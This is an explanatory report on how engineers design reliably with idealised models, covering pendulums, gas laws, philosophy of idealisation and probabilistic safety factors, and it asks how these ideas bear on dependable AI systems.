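# Idealised Engineering Models and Reliable Design, from Structures to AI Systems

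## Idealised models and why engineers choose them

An idealised model is a description of a system that deliberately assumes something false to make the mathematics manageable. Structural engineers treat steel as perfectly uniform and a joint as either perfectly rigid or perfectly free to turn. Electronics engineers treat an amplifier as a device that multiplies its input by a constant. Aerodynamicists often start work on a wing by assuming that air has no viscosity. Engineers know that these models are false and can usually say in what respects, but the bridges, amplifiers and aircraft they design with them mostly work.

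This should be puzzling, because lives depend every day on engineers' calculations from false premises, which carry no guarantee of a true conclusion. The puzzle also bears on a newer, practical disagreement among people who want dependable AI systems. They disagree about whether those systems need a design theory of this sort, or whether enough measurement of what the systems do can replace it.

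### Model, simplification, idealisation, approximation

A model here is any description that an engineer can use for calculations in place of the thing itself. Zachary del Rosario (2025), in *All models are wrong*, gives the example of wire rope, which is a bundle of braided wires. An engineer choosing the rope's thickness models it as a solid cylinder, divides the force by the cross-sectional area to get the stress, and compares that stress with the strength of the material. The cylinder is good enough for choosing a thickness but useless for deciding how to weave the wires, because it doesn't represent them.

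Simplification means leaving things out. For example, a model of the solar system can give each planet's position over time and omit colour and chemistry without including anything false. Idealisation introduces false assumptions, such as that planets are perfect spheres or that the ice on a rink has no friction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* makes roughly this distinction and reports that philosophers dispute it. Omitting a cause that matters comes close to claiming that it is absent.

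An approximation is an inexact description whose error is meant to be small and can often be bounded. The clearest account of how it differs from an idealisation comes from the philosopher of science John Norton. His example, in Norton (2012), *Approximation and Idealization*, is a body falling through a thin medium that resists it slightly. With gravity g and a small friction coefficient k, its speed after time t is

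v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

Early in the fall, the first term is nearly the whole answer, so v = gt is a good approximation of the real body's speed. The next term shows that the fractional error is about kt/2. An idealisation is a fictitious body that stands in for the real one, in this case a body falling in a vacuum, and the same formula gives its speed exactly.

This distinction matters when the stand-in has properties that the real object never comes near. Norton takes a sphere of radius one and stretches it in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The obvious stand-in for a very long one is an infinite cylinder of the same radius, whose ratio of surface area to volume is 2. But as the ellipsoid gets longer, its ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, not 2. An engineer who used the cylinder to estimate how fast such a body loses heat through its surface would underestimate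 the surface area by about 15%, however long the body was.

How much error is tolerable depends on the job. Norton observes that a 10% error can be a good approximation in one context and a gross mismatch in another, and that a clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block when studying how it stacks but a bad one when studying how it floats. To judge whether a model is good enough, engineers therefore need both a specification and a validated range. A specification states what the system must and must not do, and under which conditions. A validated range is the set of conditions within which somebody has checked the model against measurement.

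### The properties that make a model convenient

Engineers rarely choose false assumptions arbitrarily. Most give the model one of a few mathematical properties, each of which saves the designer a particular kind of work.

Linearity is the most familiar idealisation. A system is linear when its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each alone, and when doubling an input doubles the response. Suppose a bridge must withstand traffic, wind, snow and temperature changes, each at any of five levels, which makes 625 combinations. With a linear model, the engineer solves four cases, one for each kind of load, and gets all the combinations by scaling and adding. With a nonlinear model, each combination needs its own calculation, and the worst case may still lie between the five levels.

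*Linear Systems and Review*, a chapter of The Feynman Lectures on Physics, says that linear systems get so much attention "because we can solve them!" and that people in physics and engineering spend perhaps half their time on linear equations. A better reason is that many systems respond linearly to small disturbances, since almost any smooth curve looks straight if you look at a short enough piece of it. A spring stretches in proportion to a gentle pull, but a hard pull breaks it. Similarly, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes points out that tilting a wing a little more into the wind adds a little lift, but tilting it a lot makes the wing stall.

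Time invariance means that the same input produces the same response whenever it is applied. If a structure is also linear, a designer can strike it once with a hammer, record how it rings, and use that recording to calculate its response to any force. The force is treated as a rapid series of blows of different strengths, and the response is the sum of the recorded ringing, shifted in time and scaled for each blow. The Feynman Lectures describe this as the Green's function method. Shifting the recording is valid only if the structure does not change between blows, and anything that wears, ages or burns its own fuel does change.

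A function is convex if it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl (MIT, *The special case of convex functions*). Suppose a designer wants the lightest frame that will carry a load, and has found a set of bar thicknesses that no small change improves. If the problem is convex, no other frame that carries the load is lighter, whereas in general a very different frame might be far lighter. eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization* gives a short proof. Let x be the design and y any other, and consider moving a small fraction of the way from x towards y. By convexity, the change in weight is at most that fraction of y's weight minus x's. Since no small change improves on x, the change in weight is zero or more. So y's weight minus x's is also zero or more, which means y is no lighter than x.

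If the problem of designing a frame is convex, the designer can stop at a local optimum, because no other frame in the model is better. The mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar thought convexity mattered more than linearity. In a 1993 remark, reproduced on a University of Waterloo web page, he placed "the great watershed" of optimisation between convex and nonconvex problems. However, the frame is only the best one in the model, and optimal designs tend to sit right up against a constraint, where an error in the model does the most harm.

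Assuming that failures are independent lets engineers calculate how often components will fail together from individual failure rates, which are easy to measure. If two pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, and neither failure makes the other more likely, the chance that both fail together is one in a million. Measuring that rate directly would take millions of trials. But the calculation can be badly wrong if the pumps share a cause of failure, such as a flooded basement or a common power supply. If a shared cause accounts for one in ten of each pump's failures, both pumps fail together about once in ten thousand demands. This is a hundred times as often as calculated, even though each pump on its own appears exactly as reliable as before.

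Composability means that engineers can analyse the parts of a system separately and work out the behaviour of the whole from the results. Two amplifier stages that each multiply a signal by ten will together multiply it by a hundred only if connecting the second does not disturb the first. If the first stage has an output resistance of 1,000 ohms and the second an input resistance of 1,000 ohms, half the signal is lost at the connection and the total gain is fifty. Raising the input resistance to a million ohms reduces the loss to a tenth of a per cent. A data sheet listing the gain and the resistances can then serve as an abstraction, a simplified description of a component that lets others build on it without knowing how it works inside.

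In the amplifier, the engineer made composability nearly true by choosing a high input resistance. Similarly, CircuitLab's electronics textbook chapter *Linear & Nonlinear* notes that designers often build circuits that behave linearly from components that do not. Engineers build things to fit their models as well as choosing models that fit the world, which partly explains why false assumptions do less damage in engineering than they might elsewhere.

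### The pendulum

A pendulum shows all of this on a small scale, and the size of its error is easy to calculate. The ideal version has a bob that is a single point, a cord that weighs nothing and never stretches, a pivot without friction, a support that stays put, and no air. Let L be the length of the cord and θ the angle from the vertical, in radians. Gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force mg sin θ, and the bob's acceleration along the arc is L times the second derivative of θ. The mass m cancels, leaving

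d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

This equation is nonlinear, and no combination of ordinary functions solves it. For small angles, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) θ

which is linear and has a solution that any first-year student can check: θ = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the angle at which the bob starts. One full swing takes

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

The starting angle no longer appears in the formula, so in this model wide and narrow swings take the same time, as Galileo believed. The formula is also easy to solve for length. A clockmaker who wants a period of two seconds needs L = gT₀²/4π², or about 99 centimetres, and can easily see that doubling the period means quadrupling the length.

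To find out how wrong this is, go back to the equation with sin θ in it and use energy. At the top of the swing the bob is at rest and all its energy comes from its height. Lower down, the lost height has become speed. Solving for the speed and adding up the time over a quarter of a swing leads, after a change of variable that Lima and Arun set out in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, to

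T = 4√(L/g) × ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), with φ running from 0 to π/2 and k = sin(θ₀/2)

For small k the quantity under the integral is close to 1 + ½k² sin²φ. The average of sin²φ over a quarter turn is one half, so the period begins T₀(1 + k²/4 + …), and the series in LibreTexts continues with 9k⁴/64. For a modest swing k is nearly θ₀/2, which turns k²/4 into θ₀²/16:

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

Lima and Arun credit this correction to Bernoulli, in 1749. At a swing of 10 degrees, θ₀ is 0.175 radians and θ₀²/16 is 0.0019, so the simple formula is out by about 0.2%. That is comparable to the effect of the slight change in gravity when the pendulum is moved to another latitude. At 60 degrees, θ₀ is 1.047 radians and the error is about 7%. The table compares the correction with the full integral. Its entries for 22.5, 45 and 90 degrees follow from periods that Graber-Mitchell (2018) calculated in *Finding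 the period of a simple pendulum*.

| Swing from the vertical | Full period exceeds 2π√(L/g) by | Bernoulli's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 22.5° | 0.97% | 0.96% |
| 45° | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 60° | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| 90° | 18.0% | 15.4% |

Whether the simple pendulum is a good model depends on the specification. Lima and Arun find that the swing must stay below 7 degrees for the formula to give the period to within 0.1%, but can be about 22 degrees for 1%. Clocks need much greater accuracy because their errors accumulate. *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012) gives the example of a grandfather clock that swings 5 degrees and loses between four and eight minutes a week when its length is set by the simple formula. (Bernoulli's correction gives just under five.) To keep the loss to ten seconds a week, the swing would have to stay below one degree. In practice, clockmakers compare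 the clock with a better one and adjust the length. After that, a steady error in the formula no longer matters, and only changes in the swing do.

All of these errors come from one approximation, and anyone can calculate them by hand. The equation also idealises the pendulum by leaving out the weight of the cord and the drag of the air, even in the version with sin θ, so an exact solution still describes an object that nobody can build. If a uniform rod of the same length, swinging from one end, replaces the weightless cord and its bob, the period is about 18% shorter than the formula gives, even for the tiniest swing. That error is as large as the one at 90 degrees, and no further term in Bernoulli's series would account for it.

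One can build a pendulum close to the ideal one and measure it. Lima and Arun hung a 0.4-kilogram lead cylinder on 1.5 metres of cotton sewing thread and timed it electronically as the bob cut a laser beam. They chose lead because a small, heavy bob meets little air resistance, and rejected nylon cord because it stretched. Their timings, at swings of up to 90 degrees, lay closer to the theoretical curve than two earlier sets of measurements, which had drifted away from it above 35 degrees. They attributed the drift to air damping. Their work validates the full integral over that range of swings, though strictly only for pendulums built, like theirs, to resemble the model, with a heavy, compact bob on light thread.

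The simple formula is still useful, even though a computer can solve the equation with sin θ in it to any accuracy. The Feynman Lectures already held that numerical methods could deal with any equation of physical interest, and they are the better choice for simulating a pendulum over many swings. Graber-Mitchell shows that at 45 degrees the simple model is half a period out of step after about 13 swings. But solving an idealised equation more accurately does not remove its idealisations. For the plain rod, a computer's answer would be as wrong as the formula's until someone included the rod's weight. The formula also shows more clearly than a column of numbers that the period depends on the square root of the length and not on the mass, which a designer wants to know before choosing either.

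### Theory and data as two ends of a scale

The work described so far has been close to theory-based design, in which engineers use a stated model to predict how something will behave before anyone builds it, and use tests to check the model. In data-driven design, the builder fits behaviour to examples or finds it by trial, and justifies the result mainly by its measured performance.

A clockmaker who knew no physics could still make good clocks from data, by timing a hundred pendulums of different lengths, drawing a smooth curve through the results, and reading off the length for any period. Within the range of lengths tested, the curve might well be more accurate than the formula, because the measurements include the effects of the real cord and air. The curve would not help with a pendulum for use on the Moon, but the formula includes g, so it gives an answer (a period about two and a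 half times as long as on Earth) and a reason to believe it. However, the formula assumes small angles, and a user who forgets this could wrongly apply it to a swing of 60 degrees.

Data-driven design also relies on assumptions, which can be harder to see because nobody had to write them down as equations. Del Rosario gives the example of companies that believed their face-recognition systems were accurate because the systems identified the right faces in the training data. The companies assumed that the data represented most people, but outside researchers showed that some of the datasets contained too few nonwhite faces.

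Most engineering combines measurement with theory. Naval architects tow a small model of a ship through a tank to measure its drag, but they cannot multiply the drag on a 1:100 model by a hundred to get the drag on the ship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear, and it takes a thorough study to establish. Engineers therefore need a theory of scaling before they can use a test on the model to predict anything about the ship. Designers of thin-walled cylinders start from theory instead, and reduce the predicted buckling load by a factor that comes from tests.

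When engineers combine theory with testing, it can be hard to tell which one makes a design reliable. The engineering blogger surjan describes a dispute over the Tsai-Wu criterion, a formula that predicts when composites such as carbon fibre will break by treating the fibre and the glue as one uniform material. Companies that use it calibrate it with extensive tests on small samples, then parts, then whole assemblies. L. J. Hart-Smith, an engineer at Boeing for forty years, objected that such tests at best validate the design, and only create the illusion of having validated the theory. This is one critic's view, reported by a sympathetic blogger without figures on how well the criterion predicts. Still, if engineers adjust a theory's constants until it agrees with certain tests, that agreement is no evidence that the theory will hold anywhere else.

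surjan goes on to argue that empirical models are harder to fake, because they are products of painful failures. That seems too generous to data. The face-recognition datasets were empirical, and they misled the people who relied on them. Engineers at either end of the scale have to know where their evidence runs out. They also have other protection, since they add safety margins and use feedback to correct errors as they arise, and neither of those requires the model to be true.

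The dispute about AI depends on three questions, best taken in order. Can a false model support reliable design at all, or does engineers' track record have another explanation? If it can, what conditions must hold, given that the same formula is off by 0.2% in one use and 7% in another? And do AI systems, whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, meet those conditions?

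## When a false model gives usable answers

A false model can support reliable design when its false assumptions do little harm to the particular answer the designer needs. Philosophers of science have tried for decades to explain why this happens so often. Most of them had physics, biology or economics in mind, not designs that people physically rely on, so their explanations need checking against engineering cases.

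### Putting the complications back

Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) offers the most reassuring explanation. Scientists simplify to get a calculation started, and can later put the complications back one at a time. If the answer changes only slightly, or in a way that theory explains, they have some reason to trust the simple model. One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, in which the electron obeys Newton's mechanics. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) recounts how Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. His version predicted fine detail in hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's did not predict, and it reduced to Bohr's for slow electrons.

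Engineers more often meet the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. It assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract each other. Van der Waals's equation puts both effects back:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures the attraction between molecules and b measures the volume they occupy. Both vary from gas to gas, and setting them to zero restores the ideal gas law. With standard values of a and b, the correction at atmospheric pressure and 47°C is about 0.05% for nitrogen and 0.4% for carbon dioxide.

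The result is quite different if each gas is so dense that a mole of it fills only a tenth of a litre:

| Pressure at 47°C, in bar | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 266 | 266 |
| Effect of the molecules' own volume | +168 | +200 |
| Effect of attraction | −137 | −366 |
| Van der Waals's equation | 297 | 100 |

In nitrogen, the two effects cause large errors that nearly cancel, so the ideal law is only about 10% low. Someone who tested only nitrogen might decide that neither effect mattered much, but the errors do not nearly cancel in carbon dioxide.

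Cases like this make it hard to justify assumptions one at a time. In *Deidealization*, which uses examples from economics, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) point out that factors too small to matter individually may matter together. They add that modellers often cannot remove an assumption without rebuilding the mathematics around it. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the philosopher Collin Rice calls such entangled assumptions holistic distortions. Structural engineers have the same trouble with linearity, because without it they can no longer add up separate load cases.

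Luo and Chua accept much of this, but think the critics have asked too much of McMullin. Nobody has a complete description of a gas to compare the ideal gas law with, and even van der Waals's equation treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. Comparing the ideal gas law with van der Waals's equation still shows that the simpler law works at low pressure and high temperature. Luo and Chua also count agreement with measurement as a check on an idealisation, even where no better theory exists. This is often the check that matters most to a designer, because a bridge must be safe to cross now, even if the false assumption in its model could be removed later.

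### Learning from the misfit

McMullin sees false assumptions mainly as a convenience. In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt thinks their falsity can be useful in itself, and lists twelve uses for a false model.

His main example is the mapping of genes. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of six genes on a fruit fly's X chromosome from how often pairs of them separated in inheritance. He assumed that genes further apart separate more often. If gene B lies between A and C, the frequencies for A–B and B–C should then add up to the frequency for A–C. They did for genes close together, but for distant genes the A–C frequency fell short of the sum, and the shortfall grew with distance. Sturtevant attributed this to chromosomes sometimes exchanging segments twice between A and C, which puts the two genes back together, so neither exchange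 is counted. He could detect these double exchanges only because he knew what simple addition would have given.

According to Wimsatt, people can learn from a model's misfit only if they can trace it to a particular part of the model. A modeller who adjusts constants until everything fits can no longer do this.

Another item on his list, using two false models to mark the ends of a range, is clearly useful in engineering. A uniform beam under an even load sags five times as much in the middle when its ends can turn freely as when they are clamped rigid. Real joints fall between the two, and an engineer who cannot model them may find that even the larger sag is acceptable. But the model with freely turning ends gives no bending at the supports, so an engineer who took it as the worst case for everything could miss cracks there.

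Wimsatt also recommends looking for results that hold in several models with different false assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins called these robust theorems. Luo and Chua give an example from the theory of black holes. Physicists long suspected that singularities, where the theory breaks down, appeared in their models only because they had assumed perfect symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions. Such agreement is good evidence that the symmetry assumption was not responsible for the result, but it does not test assumptions that all the models share.

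Scientists can learn from a misfit between a model and reality, but a misfit found after a bridge opens can be disastrous. Wimsatt's approach therefore suits design only if engineers can find the misfits early and at low cost, in test pieces and prototypes.

Michael Weisberg sorted these practices by purpose in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). Scientists adopt Galilean idealisations, the kind McMullin described, for convenience and hope to remove them later. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that produce the phenomenon, with no plan to restore the rest. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several incompatible models for different jobs. Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that this last category misdescribes one of the most important uses of multiple models today, which is running them as ensembles. A simpler difficulty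 for design is that the purpose of an idealisation doesn't change the error it causes. Two engineers might leave friction out of the same calculation, one to save time and the other because she thinks friction is irrelevant, and their answers would be wrong by the same amount.

### How errors reach the answer

To judge whether a false model will give usable answers in a particular calculation, a designer can usually check two conditions. Small errors in the assumptions must produce only small errors in the quantity of interest, and the effects the model omits must stay small throughout the range of use.

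Plain subtraction shows how small errors can grow. Suppose that 1,000 litres of oil a second enter a pipeline and 990 leave it, so that 10 are leaking. If the meter at the inlet reads 1% low, it shows 990 and the leak disappears. If it reads 1% high, the leak appears to be 20. A 1% error in the first figure has become a 100% error in the result. In general, when y = a − b, a fractional error in a grows by the factor

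a/(a − b)

which is 100 here. If the operator had wanted the sum of the two flows, the same meter would have put it out by only 0.5%. The pendulum is also forgiving, since a 1% error in its length changes the period by only about half a per cent.

The subtraction can be hidden inside a formula. When a machine shakes a structure at frequency f, the structure moves more than it would under a steady push of the same strength. If nothing damps the motion and f is below the structure's natural frequency f₀ (the one at which it rings after a blow), the motion is larger by the factor

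1/(1 − (f/f₀)²)

Suppose the true natural frequency is 1% below the designer's figure. If she expected the machine to run at 50% of the natural frequency, she calculated a factor of 1.33, and the true factor is 1.34. At 95%, she calculated about 10, and the true factor is nearly 13. At 99%, she calculated 50, but the formula gives infinity when the true frequency is used.

Real structures do not move infinitely far, because friction and other losses drain energy from the motion. The formula leaves out this damping. At half the natural frequency, a typical light damping (2% of the amount that would stop the structure oscillating at all) changes the factor by only about 0.04%. At the natural frequency, damping is all that limits the motion, and the same 2% holds the factor to 25. An engineer therefore needs to know the frequency at which the machine will run to judge whether damping is negligible.

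A designer who understands this can often satisfy both conditions by stiffening the floor or changing the motor's speed until the two frequencies are far apart. She can then use the crude formula safely. Designers don't always have this option. Thin shells, for example, can buckle far below their theoretical load because of dents too small to notice.

Omitted effects can also grow after the design is finished. Knuuttila and Morgan, following the economist Marcel Boumans, distinguish three assumptions modellers make about the influences they leave out: that some are absent, that others are present but too weak to matter, and that others are strong but constant. The calculations for an ordinary steel frame include all three. An engineer may assume that there is no fire, that the extra bending caused by the frame's sideways lean is negligible, and that the steel keeps its strength. A single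 fire can make all three false, because steel has lost roughly half its strength at around 600°C and the frame leans further as it softens.

### Changing the world to suit the model

Engineers do not have to wait and hope that omitted effects stay small. They can spend money on keeping them small.

Nancy Cartwright built a philosophy of science around this practice. In 1983 she argued that the laws of physics, unlike those of biology, are "not even true for the most part, or approximately true". The law of gravity gives the motion of two bodies only if no other force acts on them, and some other force always does. Strictly, then, the law describes objects in models. In *Where do laws of nature come from?* she attributed the regular behaviour that people do observe to what she calls nomological (law-producing) machines. Such a machine, for example a battery, is a fixed enough arrangement of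 parts, with stable enough capacities, in a stable enough environment. Elsewhere she writes that the behaviour stays regular so long as nothing interferes.

The solar system is a natural nomological machine, but most of the useful ones are manufactured. Steelmakers sell steel in grades with a guaranteed minimum strength, and bolts come in standard sizes. Electricians run signals through shielded cable. McMullin, in a passage that Bakshi quotes, used the term causal idealisation for the scientific version, in which experimenters simplify the physical world itself to get a clear answer from it. The writer David Chapman likewise argues on his website Meaningness that computers are possible only because manufacturers, after decades of work and billions of dollars, can produce transistors that match their specifications within a known error.

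Railways simplify the world on a much larger scale. Rails fix a train's path, so its driver controls little besides speed, and a signalling engineer can space the signals with a formula from a school textbook. At speed v and steady deceleration d, the stopping distance is v²/(2d). A train travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared stops in about 640 metres. That assumes clean rails, and if wet leaves halve the deceleration, the train needs nearly 1,300 metres. Railway companies can cut back trees and clean the track, as well as change the formula.

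Cartwright's critics mostly dispute her claim about how far laws reach. She explicitly separates a law's truth from its universality, and holds that even a true law need not be universal. Hoefer replies that the record of physics is strong evidence for universal laws. Lipton observes that people have built precise models of only a few situations, mostly in laboratories, but that this failure is compatible with a complete set of laws that nobody may ever know. A designer can ignore most of this argument, but some of it matters because somebody has to design the shielding that keeps out disturbances. To protect a microscope from a building's vibrations, for example, an engineer puts it on soft mounts. If the building shakes at five times the natural frequency of the microscope on its mounts, they pass on about 1/(5² − 1) of the movement, or 4%. That calculation applies the laws of motion to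 an ordinary building that nobody has simplified. Cartwright can answer that the mounts are themselves a small nomological machine, but the engineer still needs to know how the building beneath them moves.

A car on a city street meets weather, roadworks and cyclists that no manufacturer has standardised, and a public chatbot receives whatever people type. When nobody controls the surroundings, the designer can't make the effects her model omits small by construction. She can restrict where and when people use the system, which gives her some control over its surroundings. She can have it stop in unfamiliar conditions, provided that it can detect them and that stopping is safe. Or she can have it measure and correct its own errors. Otherwise she has to show that the system copes with the surroundings as they are, which is a much larger task than validating a model of a train. Wimsatt describes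 a habit that makes this task harder. When a model fits badly because its assumptions about the environment are false, researchers tend to add detail about the inside of the system instead of correcting those assumptions.

### Categories without an error to bound

Chapman thinks that small error, the criterion used so far in this report, cannot fully explain why a false model is usable. He says a good approximation has a domain in which it works and a numerical limit on its error there. The straight-line model of an amplifier has both. But a stretch of DNA is never a gene "to within an error bound". It may be one, not be one, or sort of be one. Similarly, programmers say that software "more or less" has a model-view-controller architecture, a standard way of separating data from display and user input, but no number measures how closely the software fits that description. Such descriptions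 work when many background conditions hold, and people usually can't list them.

His argument is right about the categories as they stand, but engineers can sometimes replace a category with something measurable. *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), by the aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, describes such a case. After the First World War, American pilots agreed that some aircraft handled well and others badly, but designers had no numbers to aim for. Over about 25 years, engineers and test pilots found quantities that matched the pilots' opinions, such as how hard a pilot must pull on the stick for each g of acceleration. They then wrote limits on these quantities into specifications.

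Vincenti argues more broadly that much of what engineers know is not applied science. It includes specifications like these, tables of test data, and practical judgement about what a factory can make. Such knowledge can go out of date without anyone noticing, because there may be no theory to show what it depends on. The stick forces were a by-product of air pressing on the control surfaces. When hydraulic controls stopped transmitting that force to the pilot's hand, designers had to add an artificial one.

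Measurement helps less in a computing example. In *We're Reaping Just What We Sowed*, published in Communications of the ACM, Micah Beck complains that textbooks call TCP "reliable". TCP is the set of rules by which computers check and resend data over the internet, and it does not catch every error. One could instead state an error rate. TCP attaches a 16-bit checksum, which can take 65,536 values, to each packet of data. If a fault scrambles packets at random, about one damaged packet in 65,536 will still pass. But the checksum is a sum, so a fault that swaps two 16-bit blocks never changes it. The rate is therefore an error bound only for faults of the expected kind, which is close to what Chapman means by background conditions that nobody can list. Beck reports that developers in scientific computing, who can't tolerate such errors, add a separate check on the whole file.

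In other cases there may be nothing definite to measure. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, considers someone who wants a tasteful flat but has no exact standard of taste. Standard economic theory requires her to have exact preferences. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that she ought to have them, but points out that this doesn't settle which ones. An economist who assigns her a precise scale is making part of it up. A numerical score for a word like "tasteful" or "helpful" in an engineer's specification may also be partly made up, and a small error in the score would then not guarantee a good product. So Chapman's conclusion holds, but for fewer categories than he suggests.

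### Precision, realism and generality

Thoma traces the case against too much precision to Levins, who argued in 1966 that biologists face a trade-off between precision, realism and generality when they build models, and that they should sometimes give up exact predictions to get a model that is realistic and covers many cases. Thoma also cites Elliott-Graves (2020), who found that the case for imprecise models is strongest where systems are complex and their causes differ from case to case.

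The trade-off holds even for van der Waals's equation, which looks like a counterexample because it is more realistic than the ideal gas law, covers a wider range of conditions, and still gives exact figures. The equation applies to any gas while its constants a and b are left as letters, but it can't give pressures until they have values. The values for nitrogen give pressures only for nitrogen, so somebody has to measure both constants again for every other gas.

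Most designers willingly give up generality. A detailed computer model of one bridge, with its actual steel and foundations, is of little use for the next bridge, but it only has to work for the first. The theory of sorting, another of Beck's examples, gives up realism instead. It counts the steps a program needs to sort a list of any length, in any initial order. In the worst case, a basic version of the popular method Quicksort needs hundreds of billions of comparisons for a list of a million items, while a method called merge sort needs about 20 million. Programmers use Quicksort anyway, because it uses a computer's memory efficiently and the worst case is unlikely in many realistic applications. That is a sensible choice for data from a company's own payroll, but on a public website, a stranger who knows the program can construct the worst-case list and submit it.

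## Margins, feedback and redundancy

Engineers often can't make a model accurate or keep the effects it omits small, but they have three long-established ways to get a dependable result. They can make the system stronger than the model requires, measure its output and correct it, or add redundant parts so that the sound ones outvote the faulty ones. None of these methods requires an accurate model, but each depends on some other assumption about the system, and the protection can disappear if that assumption is false.

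### From one safety factor to a probability

The oldest kind of margin is a single number. An engineer calculates the stress in a beam under its expected load and keeps it below a fixed fraction of the stress the steel can bear. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history by the structural engineer Bruce Ellingwood, gives the example of a limit at 60% of the stress at which steel starts to stretch permanently, which is a safety factor of 5/3. Committees chose the factor by judgement, so nobody knew what risk of failure it implied. They have mostly lowered it over the past century.

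In 1980 Ellingwood and three colleagues set out the faults of this method in a report for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). One fault is that the same factor makes some structures much safer than others. Suppose two roofs carry the same total load, but the load is mostly the roof's own concrete on the first and mostly snow on the second. Engineers can estimate the weight of concrete much better than the weight of next winter's snow, so the first roof is safer.

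The other fault appears when loads oppose each other. In one of the report's examples, the weight of a structure presses on its base with 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls up on one edge with 500. The difference is a tension of 100, and the material can take 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load is 20% higher than expected, the tension is 600 − 400 = 200, which leaves no margin. The same kind of subtraction hid the leak in the oil pipeline. Here it multiplies the percentage error in the wind load by 500/(500 − 400), or 5. According to the report, engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

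The remedy was to treat strength and load as uncertain quantities. Let R be the strength and S the load, both normally distributed (following a bell curve) and independent of each other. The structure fails if R − S is negative. On average, R − S equals the mean of R minus the mean of S, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between that average margin and zero:

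β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The probability of failure is then the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. If strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, and load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the square root is 25 and β is 2, so the probability of failure is about 2.3%. Raising the mean strength to 200, with a standard deviation of 20, increases β to about 3.5 and reduces the probability of failure to about 2 in 10,000. The same change raises the old safety factor only from 1.5 to 2.

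The two roofs can have the same safety factor but different probabilities of failure. Suppose each has an average load of 100 and an average strength of 167, which gives a safety factor of 5/3. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 10% of the average for strength and concrete weight, and 25% for snow. If concrete makes up 80 of the load and snow 20, β is 3.5 and the roof fails in about one in 4,000 cases. If snow makes up 80 and concrete 20, β is 2.6 and the roof fails in about one in 190.

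Designers do not have to calculate β themselves. A committee does it for them and turns the result into separate factors for each load and for strength. For a roof under its own weight D and snow, the 1980 proposal was

(strength factor) × (nominal strength) ≥ 1.2 × D + 1.6 × (snow load)

The snow has the larger factor because it is less predictable. With a strength factor of 0.9, which the American concrete code already used for bending, the heavy roof needs a strength of 142 and the snowy one 169. On the same assumptions as earlier, their β values become 2.5 and 2.6, so both have nearly the same risk, and the heavy roof uses less material than before. A separate check for opposing loads multiplies the helpful weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.3. For the structure in the wind example, this gives a tension of 650 − 360 = 290, well over its strength of 200, so the designer has to change the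 design.

The proposed factors also contain an idealisation. Loads from occupants, wind and snow vary over time, and designing for all their lifetime peaks at once would waste material. The National Bureau of Standards team therefore used Turkstra's rule, which assumes that the worst total occurs when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at ordinary values. The rule errs on the unsafe side when the worst total comes from two loads that are both fairly high but not at their peaks. The team used it because it is simple, other research had found it a good approximation in many practical cases, and structures often fail when a single load becomes extreme.

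### Where the target comes from

The mathematics gives the risk of a design but not how much risk is acceptable. The National Bureau of Standards team took its targets from existing practice, a method engineers call calibration. They calculated β for many beams, columns and walls that satisfied the codes of the time, and found that it averaged about 3.0 for ordinary weight and snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. They then chose factors that would reproduce those levels.

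Taken literally, a β of 1.75 means that about one member in 25 would reach its limit in an earthquake within the fifty years the calculation covers. The team declined to raise β. It said the profession could show that its simplified earthquake calculations were more cautious than they looked, show that buildings were needlessly strong against ordinary weight, explain why less safety was right for earthquakes, or agree to raise the factors. It saw arguments for and against each option and left the choice to a wider debate.

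*Target Reliability*, part of the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), addresses the third of these challenges by balancing the cost of making a structure safer against the expected cost of failure. When loads vary by more than about 40%, as in many earthquake cases, the committee recommends a lower target because high reliability becomes prohibitively expensive. For the most common design situation, it suggests an annual β of 4.2, or roughly one failure in 100,000 years. The European code EN 1990 sets a β of 3.8 for an ordinary building over fifty years, or about a one in 14,000 chance of failure in that period. The equivalent annual β is 4.7, so the JCSS target allows about ten times the annual probability of failure. The European figures may change, since *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes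 an ongoing discussion of target levels.

### Paying for a poor theory

The strength R is itself a prediction, and the theory behind it may be wrong. Code writers handle this by testing many specimens to destruction and dividing each measured strength by the predicted one. If every specimen failed at exactly 80% of the prediction, the engineer could multiply all predictions by 0.8 and lose nothing. Scatter in the ratio is more expensive. Code writers treat it as one more source of variation, alongside the material and the dimensions, and combine the three (each as a fraction of the mean):

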